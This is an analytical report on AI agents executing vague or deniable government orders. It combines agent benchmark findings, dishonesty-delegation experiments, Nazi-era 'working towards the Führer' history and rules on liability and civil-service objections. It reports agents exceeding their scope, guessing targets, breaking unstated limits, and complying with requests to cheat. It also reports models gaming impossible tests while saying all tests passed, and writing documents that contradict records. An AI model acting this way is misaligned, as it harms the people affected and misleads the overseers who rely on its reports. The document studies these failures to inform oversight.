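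How often an agent asked the user questions depended on the program it ran in as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own program as in OpenCode, possibly because OpenAI's program has a built-in way to do so. An agency that buys a cautious model could lose much of that caution by running it in different software.

These agents worked with confirmation switched off, so nobody could stop a bad command. The results are therefore weak evidence about offices where staff approve each step. But approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The paper cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but people who nearly always click "yes" are likely to approve some harmful ones.

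### Missing goals, missing facts and missing limits

UnderSpecBench varies how an instruction describes the action, its target and the possible damage. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead separates three kinds of information an agent needs: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) and the constraints on what it may do. Each of its 48 tasks, such as setting access rights or transcribing audio, has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary when the goal was ambiguous, and named the file but not the result when the goal was missing.

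The study ran five models from the DeepSeek, GPT and GLM families in four programs, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run received one score for completing the intended task and another for obeying the original limits, including limits the agent had never seen. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column of the table estimates what the results would have been if someone had. For each run in which an agent asked a question, the estimate uses that agent's average result on the complete instruction.

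| Instruction | Completed the task (%) | Obeyed the limits (%) | Did both (%) | Did both, if questions had been answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
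| Missing limits | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal was unclear, agents usually failed to finish, which a supervisor would notice. When the instructions left out limits, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions. Every finished run broke a rule, but a supervisor who checked only whether the work was done would have missed the violations.

Blaming the agents for this is somewhat unfair, because they could not know a rule that nobody had told them, and the researchers had deliberately given them access to forbidden tools. The 4.7 per cent therefore measures how much depends on stating the rule, not how disobedient the agents are. An agent in a benefits office would have an advantage over them, because it could look up many of its limits in published law.

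When the instructions left out limits, the agents rarely asked about them. Answers to their questions would have raised the share of agents that obeyed the rules to only 9.4 per cent. Agents with complete instructions obeyed the rules almost every time, so those missing the limits cannot have asked in much more than one run in ten. Across all six incomplete versions of the instructions, agents asked questions in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the programs and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw.

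The two GPT models did best on complete instructions and worst, on average, on incomplete ones, so an agency that tests models only on complete instructions could buy the wrong one. Agents were also inconsistent. DeepSeek's Flash, which had the highest average success rate on incomplete instructions, succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9 per cent of cases, but all three times in only 11.0 per cent. In a benefits office, two applicants with identical files could get different results from the same order.

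### What agents gain from asking

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. Agents could question a simulated user, played by a second language model that had the missing details but revealed them only in answer to a relevant question.

Being able to ask questions produced large gains in one set of tasks, which required agents to choose among many online tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the complete version of every task in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing, it solved 47 per cent, or 78 per cent if it could ask. GPT-5.2 rose from 42 to 74 per cent, but asked in 97 per cent of its attempts. In a simulated software company, the five models tested gained only 4 to 7 percentage points, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of attempts. Willingness to ask was not enough, and the researchers often found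 poor questions, such as those that combined several questions or missed the important gap.

The 47 per cent is not a normal success rate for vague requests, since half of the versions in that set were included because agents had consistently failed without the missing detail. The comparison between asking the user and not asking is more informative, though it assumes the user knows the answer and replies at once.

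Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior also depended on what it was told about its user. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help. When the user was described as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124, and its gain on a measure of partial progress fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. An agency that tells its agent not to interrupt the minister should likewise expect fewer questions and more mistakes.

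Pu and colleagues report that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice. The AM-Bench results fit this explanation, at least for goals. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one when nobody answered their questions, but were estimated to do better when someone did. The finding about vague phrases is especially relevant to political directives such as "tighten eligibility", which seldom leave a detail out and instead use vague wording that sounds like an instruction.

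In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AM-Bench, tried to train an agent to recognize which questions are worth asking. During training, they paused a conversation and continued it several times from the same point. In some continuations the agent first asked a particular question, and in others it went on as it normally would. The question's value is the average result when the agent asked it minus the average result when the agent went on as normal. If asking leads to success in seven continuations out of ten and going on leads to success in four, the question is worth 0.3. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

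This method distinguishes useful questions from merely informative ones. If a traveller is choosing between two flights that arrive at different times, asking for the latest acceptable arrival time helps with the choice. Asking about the traveller's favourite airline doesn't help if both flights are on the same airline.

The training raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a travel-planning test from 26.7 to 63.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for the best rival method. Its accuracy in judging whether an instruction was incomplete rose from 65.7 to 84.0 per cent. But on another test, the trained agent cleared up every missing point in only 34.9 per cent of tasks, so it often noticed that something was missing without fully resolving it.

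The users were again simulated, and the added model could choose only from a fixed menu of questions. Training also requires replaying the same conversation many times and scoring the results. A ministry could do this with invented cases, but it would first have to decide what counts as a good result. For an order to "reduce the backlog", it could score the agent on closed files or on correct decisions, and the agent would learn to ask different questions depending on that choice.

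### "Remove the stale cases"

UnderSpecBench includes orders to delete stale branches and to reassign a stale issue. In a government version, the head of a benefits office might tell an agent with access to the case register to "remove the stale cases". Suppose 500 cases have had no activity for a year. In 300, the applicant has not answered a letter, while in the other 200 the applicant sent everything and the office never looked at it.

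| What the order leaves open | "Delete the stale branches" | "Remove the stale cases" |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Delete the branches or archive them | Close the cases, archive them or pass them to another team |
| The target | Branches that are old, merged or abandoned | The 300 cases, the 200 or all 500 |
| The possible damage | One developer's work, or code that a whole company uses | A list that staff consult, or the register that triggers payments |

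The software results suggest that "stale" is the most dangerous word in this order. If the head of the office had listed the case numbers, an agent could probably have coped with some vagueness about "remove". When the target wasn't specified, the tested agents tended to choose a plausible one from the information available. In a case register, an agent might go by the date of last activity and close all 500 cases, including the 200 that the office itself had neglected.

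In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the proper scope more often when they worked on shared settings. They did so in 14 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the kind of work, when the task was to change a single object, and in 60 to 77 per cent on systems that control many things at once, such as the routing of internet traffic. This result probably also carries over to a benefits office, which has similar systems. An agent that changes the rule for marking files as stale, instead of closing one file, affects every applicant, including people who apply next year.

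The percentages can't be applied to a benefits register, because nobody has run these tests on one. Harm there is also harder to undo than in software, where developers can often restore a deleted branch from another copy. A developer who owns the branches can say which ones to delete, but the head of a benefits office can't decide alone which cases to close, because the law may require notice before closure and may define when a claim lapses. These legal limits make the government task harder, although a legal definition of "stale" would make it easier because the agent would not have to guess.

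### Newer models and two people with the same name

Most of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, along with 36 earlier agents. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but the system contains two under that name.

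When the search tool showed one reservation but reported a total of two, the earlier agents acted in 54 per cent of runs. The three newer models looked up the second reservation every time and never cancelled either, so the rates from UnderSpecBench probably overstate how often the newest models would guess in a similar situation.

The improvement disappeared when the tool returned only the first match without indicating that there was another. The newer models then acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. This is mostly due to the tool's design, because its result looked exactly like a complete list with one entry. A warning in the search result that other reservations might match cut the newer models' rate to between 3 and 14 per cent, but barely changed the earlier agents' rate.

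The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the shop's software returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A search that required the customer's street before showing any account prevented these errors, as long as the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully. With this search, agents completed about as many tasks as before.

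A benefits office could use the same safeguard when two claimants have the same name, but it would not help when an order contains an ambiguous word like "stale". The newer models stopped when a search returned two matching records, and searching a case register does not show that a word in the order has two meanings. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the models would notice this kind of ambiguity.

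### Tests with public-service records

Tests on government work are scarce. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on tests for agents and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. The criteria were realistic public-sector tasks that form a whole process, and measures of cost and of fairness between groups of people.

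*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) later came closer to testing a vague government directive. The researchers created working files for four public services: a city's participatory budget, hospital staffing, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. The files contained problems for an agent to find, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. Ten models received an instruction that a busy manager might well give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing."

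Nine of the ten models had also taken part in the main experiment, which used even more open-ended instructions. These nine read the files in 90 per cent of runs but worked on one of the problems in only 3 per cent. In 32 per cent, they wrote in their reasoning that they needed an instruction. They had no way to send a question, so these runs counted as inaction. The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a document that contradicted the records.

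These agents may have held back when those in UnderSpecBench went ahead because the models differed, or because the instructions did. "Delete the old one" contains an action and lacks only a clear target, while "see what needs doing" contains no action. If the wording explains the difference, an agent told to "reduce the backlog" is more likely to guess, and one told to "improve the service" is more likely to spend a long time reading files. Kozachek and Srivastava's university was choosing an assistant to advise applicants, and it preferred a model that had produced very little because none of that model's documents contradicted the records.

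### Orders with no single right answer

UnderSpecBench, AM-Bench and LHAW start from complete instructions, so the researchers know what the user wanted and can score the agent's performance. This method assumes that a correct reading exists, which may not be true of an order worded to hold a coalition together.

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, tested agents on real ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". They built 400 conversations in which several outcomes were defensible. Four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of the conversations, and reached four different outcomes in 13.3 per cent. When the researchers repeated conversations with the same model, two runs matched between 28.6 and 69.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. People who judged some of the tasks also disagreed substantially, so the policy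 is at least partly at fault.

The agent's assigned personality also affected the outcome. With all four models, agents told to be direct refused the most refunds, and agents told to be very helpful refused the fewest. At a benefits office, an instruction like this could change how many people receive money, but the office might treat it as a matter of tone and leave it to a contractor.

When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents a specific rule for each ambiguity, their average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Amazon is free to write such rules, but a minister may have reasons to leave an instruction like "tighten eligibility" vague.

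## Vague orders and the leader who can deny them

A deniable order is vague enough that its author can later disown what others did under it. That deniability is one reason a minister might say only "tighten eligibility" without naming the means. In 1948 the US National Security Council told the planners of covert operations to arrange them so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they came to light. The aim was to deceive other countries, but officials came to use deniability within the government too. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church could not establish whether presidents had authorised CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, partly because officials had discussed the subject with one another in euphemisms.

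### How a deniable order works

Suppose a minister, talking in a corridor, tells the head of the benefits office that the backlog must be gone by March and that she does not want to hear about difficulties. She does not say how to clear it, so the head of the office decides to close the 12,000 claims that lack a medical report. The minister's diary mentions a conversation and the case register lists the closures, but no document connects the two.

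If the figure falls and nobody complains, the minister announces a success and gets the credit. If a newspaper finds a dying applicant among the 12,000, she says truthfully that she never asked anyone to close a valid claim. The head of the office cannot prove that she would have welcomed such closures, so he gets the blame.

The minister may not have planned any of this, since an order that is vague only because she didn't know the details is just as easy to disown. Her later actions are better evidence of her intent than her words. A minister who is genuinely surprised will probably reopen the claims, while one who wanted the closures is more likely to dismiss the official and keep the lower figure.

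An AI agent allows one more person to deny responsibility. The head of the office can give the agent the minister's order word for word and let it find the files. He can then say, as the minister does, that he only asked for a smaller backlog.

### "Working towards the Führer"

The best-known historical account of officials acting on a leader's presumed wishes is Ian Kershaw's *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), about Nazi Germany. Its title comes from a speech that Werner Willikens, a senior agriculture official, gave in February 1934. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he intended to do, so officials should stop waiting for instructions and "try to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He was in effect telling them to practise intent inference, and he promised that those who guessed well could one day expect to see their work suddenly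 become law.

Hitler left his subordinates much to infer. After 1933 he wrote almost no policy documents himself. One of his adjutants recalled getting decisions from him on important matters without Hitler asking for the files. His orders on civilian affairs were sporadic and cryptic, and he usually gave them orally for others to pass on. Kershaw attributes this partly to temperament and partly to Hitler's need to protect his image as an infallible leader, which meant keeping his distance from quarrels and unpopular policies.

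Hitler asked his regional party leaders in the annexed parts of Poland only that they be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to finish first. In May 1942 Greiser, who had already recommended the murder of 100,000 Jews in his territory, proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and thought it necessary to consult Hitler. Greiser replied that he did not believe Hitler "needs to be asked again", because Hitler had told him to use his own judgement about the Jews. Greiser thus extended a permission about one group of victims to another, and used it as a reason not to ask.

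Hitler did sometimes put his approval in writing. When the programme to kill mentally ill and disabled people required written authority, he ruled out a law or decree but provided a few lines on his private letterhead. By mid-1941, the programme had killed more than 70,000 people.

Hitler also seldom had to disown anything, because much of the public assumed he was not responsible. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, instigated the pogrom of November 1938 with Hitler's express approval. Many Germans nevertheless remarked that "the Führer surely did not intend this", according to *Hopping in His Matchbox*, Ascherson's review of a later biography of Hitler. They blamed the party and stayed loyal to its leader.

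Historians have long argued about how much of the Nazi regime's violence to attribute to Hitler himself. "Intentionalists" traced it to his ideology and decisions, while "functionalists" emphasised rival institutions that drove one another to extremes. Bessel (2003) wrote in *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists* that by the early 2000s most serious historians accepted some of both. But he thought a moral disagreement remained over whether explanations based on institutions neglect the guilt of individuals, as critics of functionalism had charged.

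Historians also dispute how much Hitler left to his subordinates. Kershaw himself cites research showing that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs far more than historians once believed, though usually after a favoured subordinate had prompted him with one-sided information. Peter Longerich, who published a biography of Hitler in 2015, goes further. He told Reuters that Hitler was "more closely involved in individual decisions than previously thought" (Chambers, 2015). If Longerich is right, a lack of written orders is poor evidence that a leader left the decisions to others.

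The comparison with modern government is limited, because elected ministers answer to courts, parliaments and a free press, which Hitler had destroyed or brought under control. It concerns how an organisation behaves when it rewards people for guessing what their leader wants and nobody corrects a guess that goes too far. Kershaw thought this was why the regime became steadily more extreme without Hitler having to push it.

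### Dice, dials and deniability

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to spell it out. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

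In the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to instruct a simple program to report for them. The last column of the table adds orders to a benefits office that are about as vague as those instructions.

| Method | What the participant had to specify | Share who were honest | Similar order to a benefits office |
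|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each number | About 95% | None, because the minister decides the claim herself |
| Writing rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | "Close every claim that has lacked a medical report for 30 days" |
| Choosing training data | Which of three sets of past reports the program should imitate | About 50% | "Do it the way the northern office does" |
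| Setting a dial | A point between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | "Reduce the backlog" |

A second experiment with 801 people gave nearly the same percentages, although participants could now choose whether to use the program. About half used it, and the figures for the three kinds of delegation cover only those people.

The 15 per cent needs careful reading because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, as honest. A participant who moved the dial a single notch from there counted as a partial cheat. But between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. Changing the labels on the dial made little difference.

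The drop from 95 to 75 per cent surprised the researchers. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has explicitly asked for a lie, so deniability can hardly explain why fewer people were honest in this group than when they reported in person. Delegation alone seems to have made some people less honest, and the vaguer methods reduced honesty further. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid seeing themselves as cheats. This fits the order of the results, but participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American (*People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*) that earlier research had found lying damages people's self-image. Nudging another person, or especially a machine, to lie may damage it less.

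### What people asked for and what the agents did

Officials are more likely to give an AI agent written instructions than to set a dial. In a third experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human to. When they repeated the exercise as a tax game, the difference was small. On average, people wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 per cent.

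Machines did not make people much more willing to ask for dishonesty in words, but writers and readers disagreed about what counted as asking. Outside readers thought that 40 per cent of the instructions for the dice game requested cheating, while the writers thought 25 per cent did. Scientific American reported that one participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". An aide would recognise this as a hint to cheat, but the participant could still call it an instruction to be honest.

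The bigger difference was in obedience. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions for the dice game and paid them more if they complied. When told to cheat fully, 42 per cent of them did so, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did so 93 per cent of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. About one in seven instructions was to cheat fully. Out of 1,000 instructions, that is roughly 140, of which people would carry out about 60 and GPT-4 about 130.

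In Köbis and colleagues' tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 obeyed 61 per cent of the time. Both reported with complete honesty 35 per cent of the time. The difference was that 39 per cent of the human agents compromised by declaring part of the income, which GPT-4 did only 4 per cent of the time. Officials also water down orders they dislike, for example by closing only the most hopeless files. An organisation that replaced them with GPT-4 would have lost some of this moderation.

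The researchers then tried to make the models refuse. They tested three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances". Each message appeared either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. Without any message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating in the dice game, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations of message and position. The three newer models still usually cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the request.

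A benefits office could add such a prohibition automatically to every task it gives an agent, so officials would not have to remember it. But someone must still foresee the misconduct. In a game with one rule, "Never report a false die roll" covers almost everything that can go wrong. An office can shrink a backlog improperly in many ways, and it might think to prohibit one of them, such as closing claims because a letter went to the wrong address, only after it has happened.

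### Cheating that nobody requested

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between people and machines with current models. Two experiments from late 2026 bear on the related question of whether models cheat without being asked. This may matter more for deniable orders than whether models obey a blunt request to cheat, because a minister can set an impossible deadline without mentioning cheating.

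*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks they could not complete honestly, because one test contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases. A cheating model could truthfully report that all tests had passed, much as clerks in Phoenix could meet a waiting-time goal by leaving patients off the list.

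The same two Claude models also never cheated in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which placed agents in teams of programmers. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 98 per cent of cases when a teammate admitted to cheating, and in 45 per cent when the teammate had been honest.

So the same impossible order could lead to cheating in every case or in none, depending on which model the office had bought. But these were coding tasks, and a model that refuses to fake a test result might still close 12,000 incomplete claims, because closing them doesn't look like cheating.

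An office could select a dishonest agent without meaning to. In another of the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A department that compares suppliers by how fast their agents clear claims may also reward cheating, even if everyone involved is honest.

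### From die rolls to government

Participants in the dice games could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and they did not have to defend their choices in public. If deniability mattered to them, it was mainly because it let them think well of themselves. A minister has more to gain from being able to deny an order to parliament and the press, but also more to lose if someone proves that she gave it. The games can't show which effect is stronger. They also involved only two parties, whereas a minister's wish usually passes through several officials before anyone types it into a prompt.

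A leader who uses a hint to get something improper done needs a subordinate who understands the hint and is willing to act on it. Human subordinates can refuse. More than half of the people in the dice game would not cheat fully for their principal, even though refusing cost them money. A reluctant official can also ask for the order in writing, which makes it much harder to deny. An AI agent that infers intent and doesn't object removes this obstacle. In the Robodebt scheme, a wish could become policy only if Australian officials kept quiet about legal advice, and any of them might have spoken up.

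On the other hand, an AI agent has no career to advance by going further than its principal wants. Greiser and Forster competed because Hitler could reward them, and Willikens had promised rewards to everyone who guessed well what Hitler wanted. Escalating competition should therefore be less likely among agents, unless the officials who run them are competing with one another over their figures.

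A prompt can also leave more evidence than a spoken remark, which Köbis and colleagues mention as a possible advantage of delegating to machines. In the case of the humanities grants, the plaintiffs obtained the exact question that a DOGE employee had put to ChatGPT. Investigators can also rerun a stored prompt, which they can't do with an order given to an aide. If the same model closes incomplete claims in 95 of 100 runs of "reduce the backlog", an official who had tested it could hardly claim to be surprised. This only works if the agency keeps the prompt, the agent's settings and access to the old model, and suppliers regularly retire old models.

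A stored prompt records only what somebody typed. If the minister spoke to the head of the office, who then typed "reduce the backlog", the prompt shows the office head's vague instruction but not what the minister said. The evidence therefore tends to incriminate the official who typed it and leave the leader's denial intact. A careful official could also learn from the dice game that choosing a setting is safer than writing an instruction. A setting such as "prioritise speed" looks like an ordinary management decision, while a hint about not being "too sad" would look terrible in court.

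### The democratic case for inference

Having agents stick to the wording of orders is also risky. Elected leaders cannot specify everything, and voters choose them to change what the government does. An official who reads every order as narrowly as possible can frustrate an election result without disobeying anyone. Trade unions have long used the same method against employers by working to rule. An AI agent that read orders this way throughout a department would protect whatever policies were already in place.

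Elena Kagan, now a US Supreme Court justice, made the best-known case for strong presidential direction in *Presidential Administration*, a 2001 article she published after working in Bill Clinton's White House. She argued that presidential control makes agencies more accountable, because the whole country elects the president and voters can more easily see who is responsible for a policy. She also thought it makes government more effective, because a president can set priorities across agencies that would otherwise lack direction. When Congress gives a power to an agency head, she would usually let the president direct its use, unless Congress has indicated otherwise.

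An agent that understood a president's aims could serve both of Kagan's purposes. If the president wanted sick people to get benefits sooner, the agent could search every regional office for claims delayed by a missing report and call the clinics, without separate instructions for each office. Her argument is also a reply to the worry that inference gives power to software, since the alternative is often to leave that power with unelected officials.

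But Kagan was describing a president who gave public directives and claimed the results as his own. Clinton announced what he had told agencies to do, so voters who disliked it knew whom to blame. With a deniable order, the agency does what the leader wants, but voters can't tell that the leader wanted it. Her argument therefore supports an agent that acts on a president's published aims much better than one that acts on hints, because voters can't judge a president by a private wish that only the agent has worked out.

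In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that AI could put the legal theory of the "unitary executive" into practice. Supporters of the theory believe that the Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch, but no president can supervise some two million civilian employees. AI systems that apply the president's preferences in every office could do much of that supervision. Rozenshtein saw this chiefly as a danger, because the size of the bureaucracy has helped to limit presidents.

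Someone who agrees with Kagan might welcome the same development. The disagreement depends partly on what bureaucratic friction usually prevents. An agent that removes it improves democracy if officials mostly delay lawful policies that voters chose, but removes a protection if they mostly stop unlawful or reckless ideas before these do harm. Both happen, and the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals show that officials can also make a policy harsher than its authors intended. A reasonable compromise is to let agents infer intent freely when a mistake is easy to correct, as with telephone calls to clinics, and to give a leader's presumed wishes much less weight when someone could lose their income.

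Voters also don't approve every aim of the person they elect. A president may have promised both lower spending and no cuts to disability benefits. An agent that notices the president's enthusiasm for savings could cut the benefits to lower spending, putting that enthusiasm ahead of what people voted for.

### Who answers for a wrong guess

Courts have been reluctant to let organisations blame their software. The US government tried and failed to blame ChatGPT for the labels on the humanities grants, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. Likewise, if an agent wrongly closes someone's claim, that person should be able to recover the money from the state without first finding out who made the mistake. It is harder to decide who, inside or outside the government, should then be held responsible for the agent's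 guess.

| Who answers | Argument in favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Chose the goal and could have made it clearer | May know nothing about the agent or its settings |
| The official who deployed the agent | Chose its powers and could have tested it | May have had no time to test it and no authority to change the target |
| The supplier | Trained the model and can correct it for every customer | Does not know the statute or what the leader said |

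Making leaders answer for how their vague orders are carried out would remove the reward for vagueness. British constitutional practice partly does this. In 1954, after officials had mishandled the sale of farmland at Crichel Down, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told Parliament when ministers must defend their civil servants. A minister must protect an official who carried out an explicit order or properly followed the minister's policy. A minister need not defend reprehensible conduct that he disapproved of and knew nothing about, but must still account to Parliament for it. This rule is hard to apply to deniable orders because they obscure whether the official was following an order or acting on his own initiative.

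In the United States, a leader's responsibility is mostly political. The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts. Some protection for leaders is reasonable, because a minister who had to pay for an agent's every wrong guess in a department of 50,000 people would probably forbid even useful agents.

A narrower rule could borrow from the law of war, under which military commanders can be guilty of their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, even if prosecutors find no order. In a benefits office, the rule would carry political or disciplinary consequences instead of criminal ones. The minister would not answer for the first 500 closures, which she could not have foreseen, but she would for the next 11,500 if she had seen the complaints and kept the deadline.

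The official who deployed the agent is usually easier to identify and has more control over the details. He can withhold the power to close files, or test the agent on 200 old claims first. Holding him responsible for mistakes that such a test would have revealed would give him a strong reason to run it. But this rule suits a leader who wants someone to blame, because the official would be responsible for a target he could not meet properly, while the minister who set it avoided blame. US courts would also often protect him from paying damages, since officials are generally liable only if they violate clearly established rights, and few cases yet concern agents that misread an order.

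Suppliers can prevent some mistakes that no agency could. If a company advertises that its agent asks before taking irreversible steps, and the agent closes 12,000 claims without asking, the company should bear part of the cost. Existing law only partly covers such cases. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a claimant who lost only a benefit payment would get nothing under them.

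In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the US Supreme Court protected a supplier from claims over a faulty design if the government had approved "reasonably precise specifications", the product met them, and the supplier had warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. Courts have not settled how this rule applies to AI agents, but a supplier whose customer specified only that the agent should "carry out ministerial priorities" would struggle to show that the specifications were precise. That would give suppliers their own reason to press governments for clearer instructions.

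No single rule covers a case in which the minister, the official and the supplier all contributed. Suppose the minister demanded that half the backlog be cleared by March, the official let the agent close files without testing this first, and the agent failed to ask although its supplier had promised it would. It makes sense for each of the three to answer for what they controlled: the minister for the deadline, if she had been told it was impossible; the official for the untested permission; and the supplier for the broken promise. The state can divide compensation the same way by paying the claimants at once and later recovering the supplier's share.

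This division requires evidence about who knew and decided what, and a deniable order leaves little. Without a rule for missing evidence, the minister would still benefit from saying as little as possible. One solution is to presume that she approved the means if nobody can show who chose them. She could rebut the presumption by producing an instruction that excluded those means, or by showing that she reversed the closures as soon as she learned of them. This could be unfair to a minister whose officials hid their methods from her, or who inherited an agent from her predecessor. But she is best able to make her department keep records, and under this presumption, giving the order in an unrecorded conversation would no longer protect her.

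## Written interpretations and the duty to ask before acting

When someone has to write down what a minister's order means, she loses the protection of an unrecorded conversation. Civil services and armies have long had rules that tend to have this effect, though those rules were designed only for people. Germany requires officials to object to orders they think are unlawful. In Britain, the head of a department must ask for written instructions before carrying out a plan that fails certain tests. American officers explain their plans to their commander before they act.

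### The German duty to object

Under Germany's Federal Civil Service Act, federal officials must carry out their superiors' orders but bear full personal responsibility for the legality of what they do (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024). An official who doubts that an order is lawful must immediately tell their direct superior. If the superior maintains the order and the official still has doubts, the official must raise them with the next superior up. If that superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for its legality, and can demand the confirmation in writing.

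A superior's confirmation doesn't protect an official whose act violates human dignity, or who can recognise that the act is a criminal or regulatory offence. In an emergency, a superior can insist on immediate action, and the official can ask for written confirmation straight afterwards.

The German parliament's research service explains in *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021) that responsibility shifts only after both steps, so an official who objects to one superior and then gives up remains responsible. The objection goes into the file on the matter, not the official's personnel file.

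The second step would be useful for an AI agent too. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a specialist's critical memo got no further than the management team. An agency could give its agent a second person to write to, outside the team that gave the order. Because the agency would have set up this channel, using it would not be the unauthorised whistleblowing that OpenAI and Anthropic rule out.

However, the duty covers only legality, and a vague order is rarely unlawful in itself. An order to "reduce the backlog" is lawful, although closing 12,000 claims without notice might not be. An official who chose that method would have to object to their own reading of the order. Confirmation does not improve a decision either. Before the Dutch courts changed their position in 2019, two superiors would probably have confirmed the all-or-nothing rule, and the official would have kept applying it without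 guilt.

### The British request for a direction

The most senior official in a British department is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Under the 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, accounting officers cannot accept a minister's aims "without examination" and must compare significant proposals with four standards. The last column of the table below applies these standards to the invented benefits office, which has 10,000 pending claims and an order to halve them in 90 days.

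| Standard | What it requires | How the office could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | A legal basis, Parliament's authority and an agreed budget | It closes claims without the notice that the law requires |
| Propriety | High standards of public conduct, and respect for commitments to Parliament | It registers claims as "enquiries" and reports a smaller backlog |
| Value for money | A good use of public money compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing | It approves 5,000 claims without checks |
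| Feasibility | Accurate delivery on time with the resources available | It promises 5,000 proper decisions when staff can make 3,000 |

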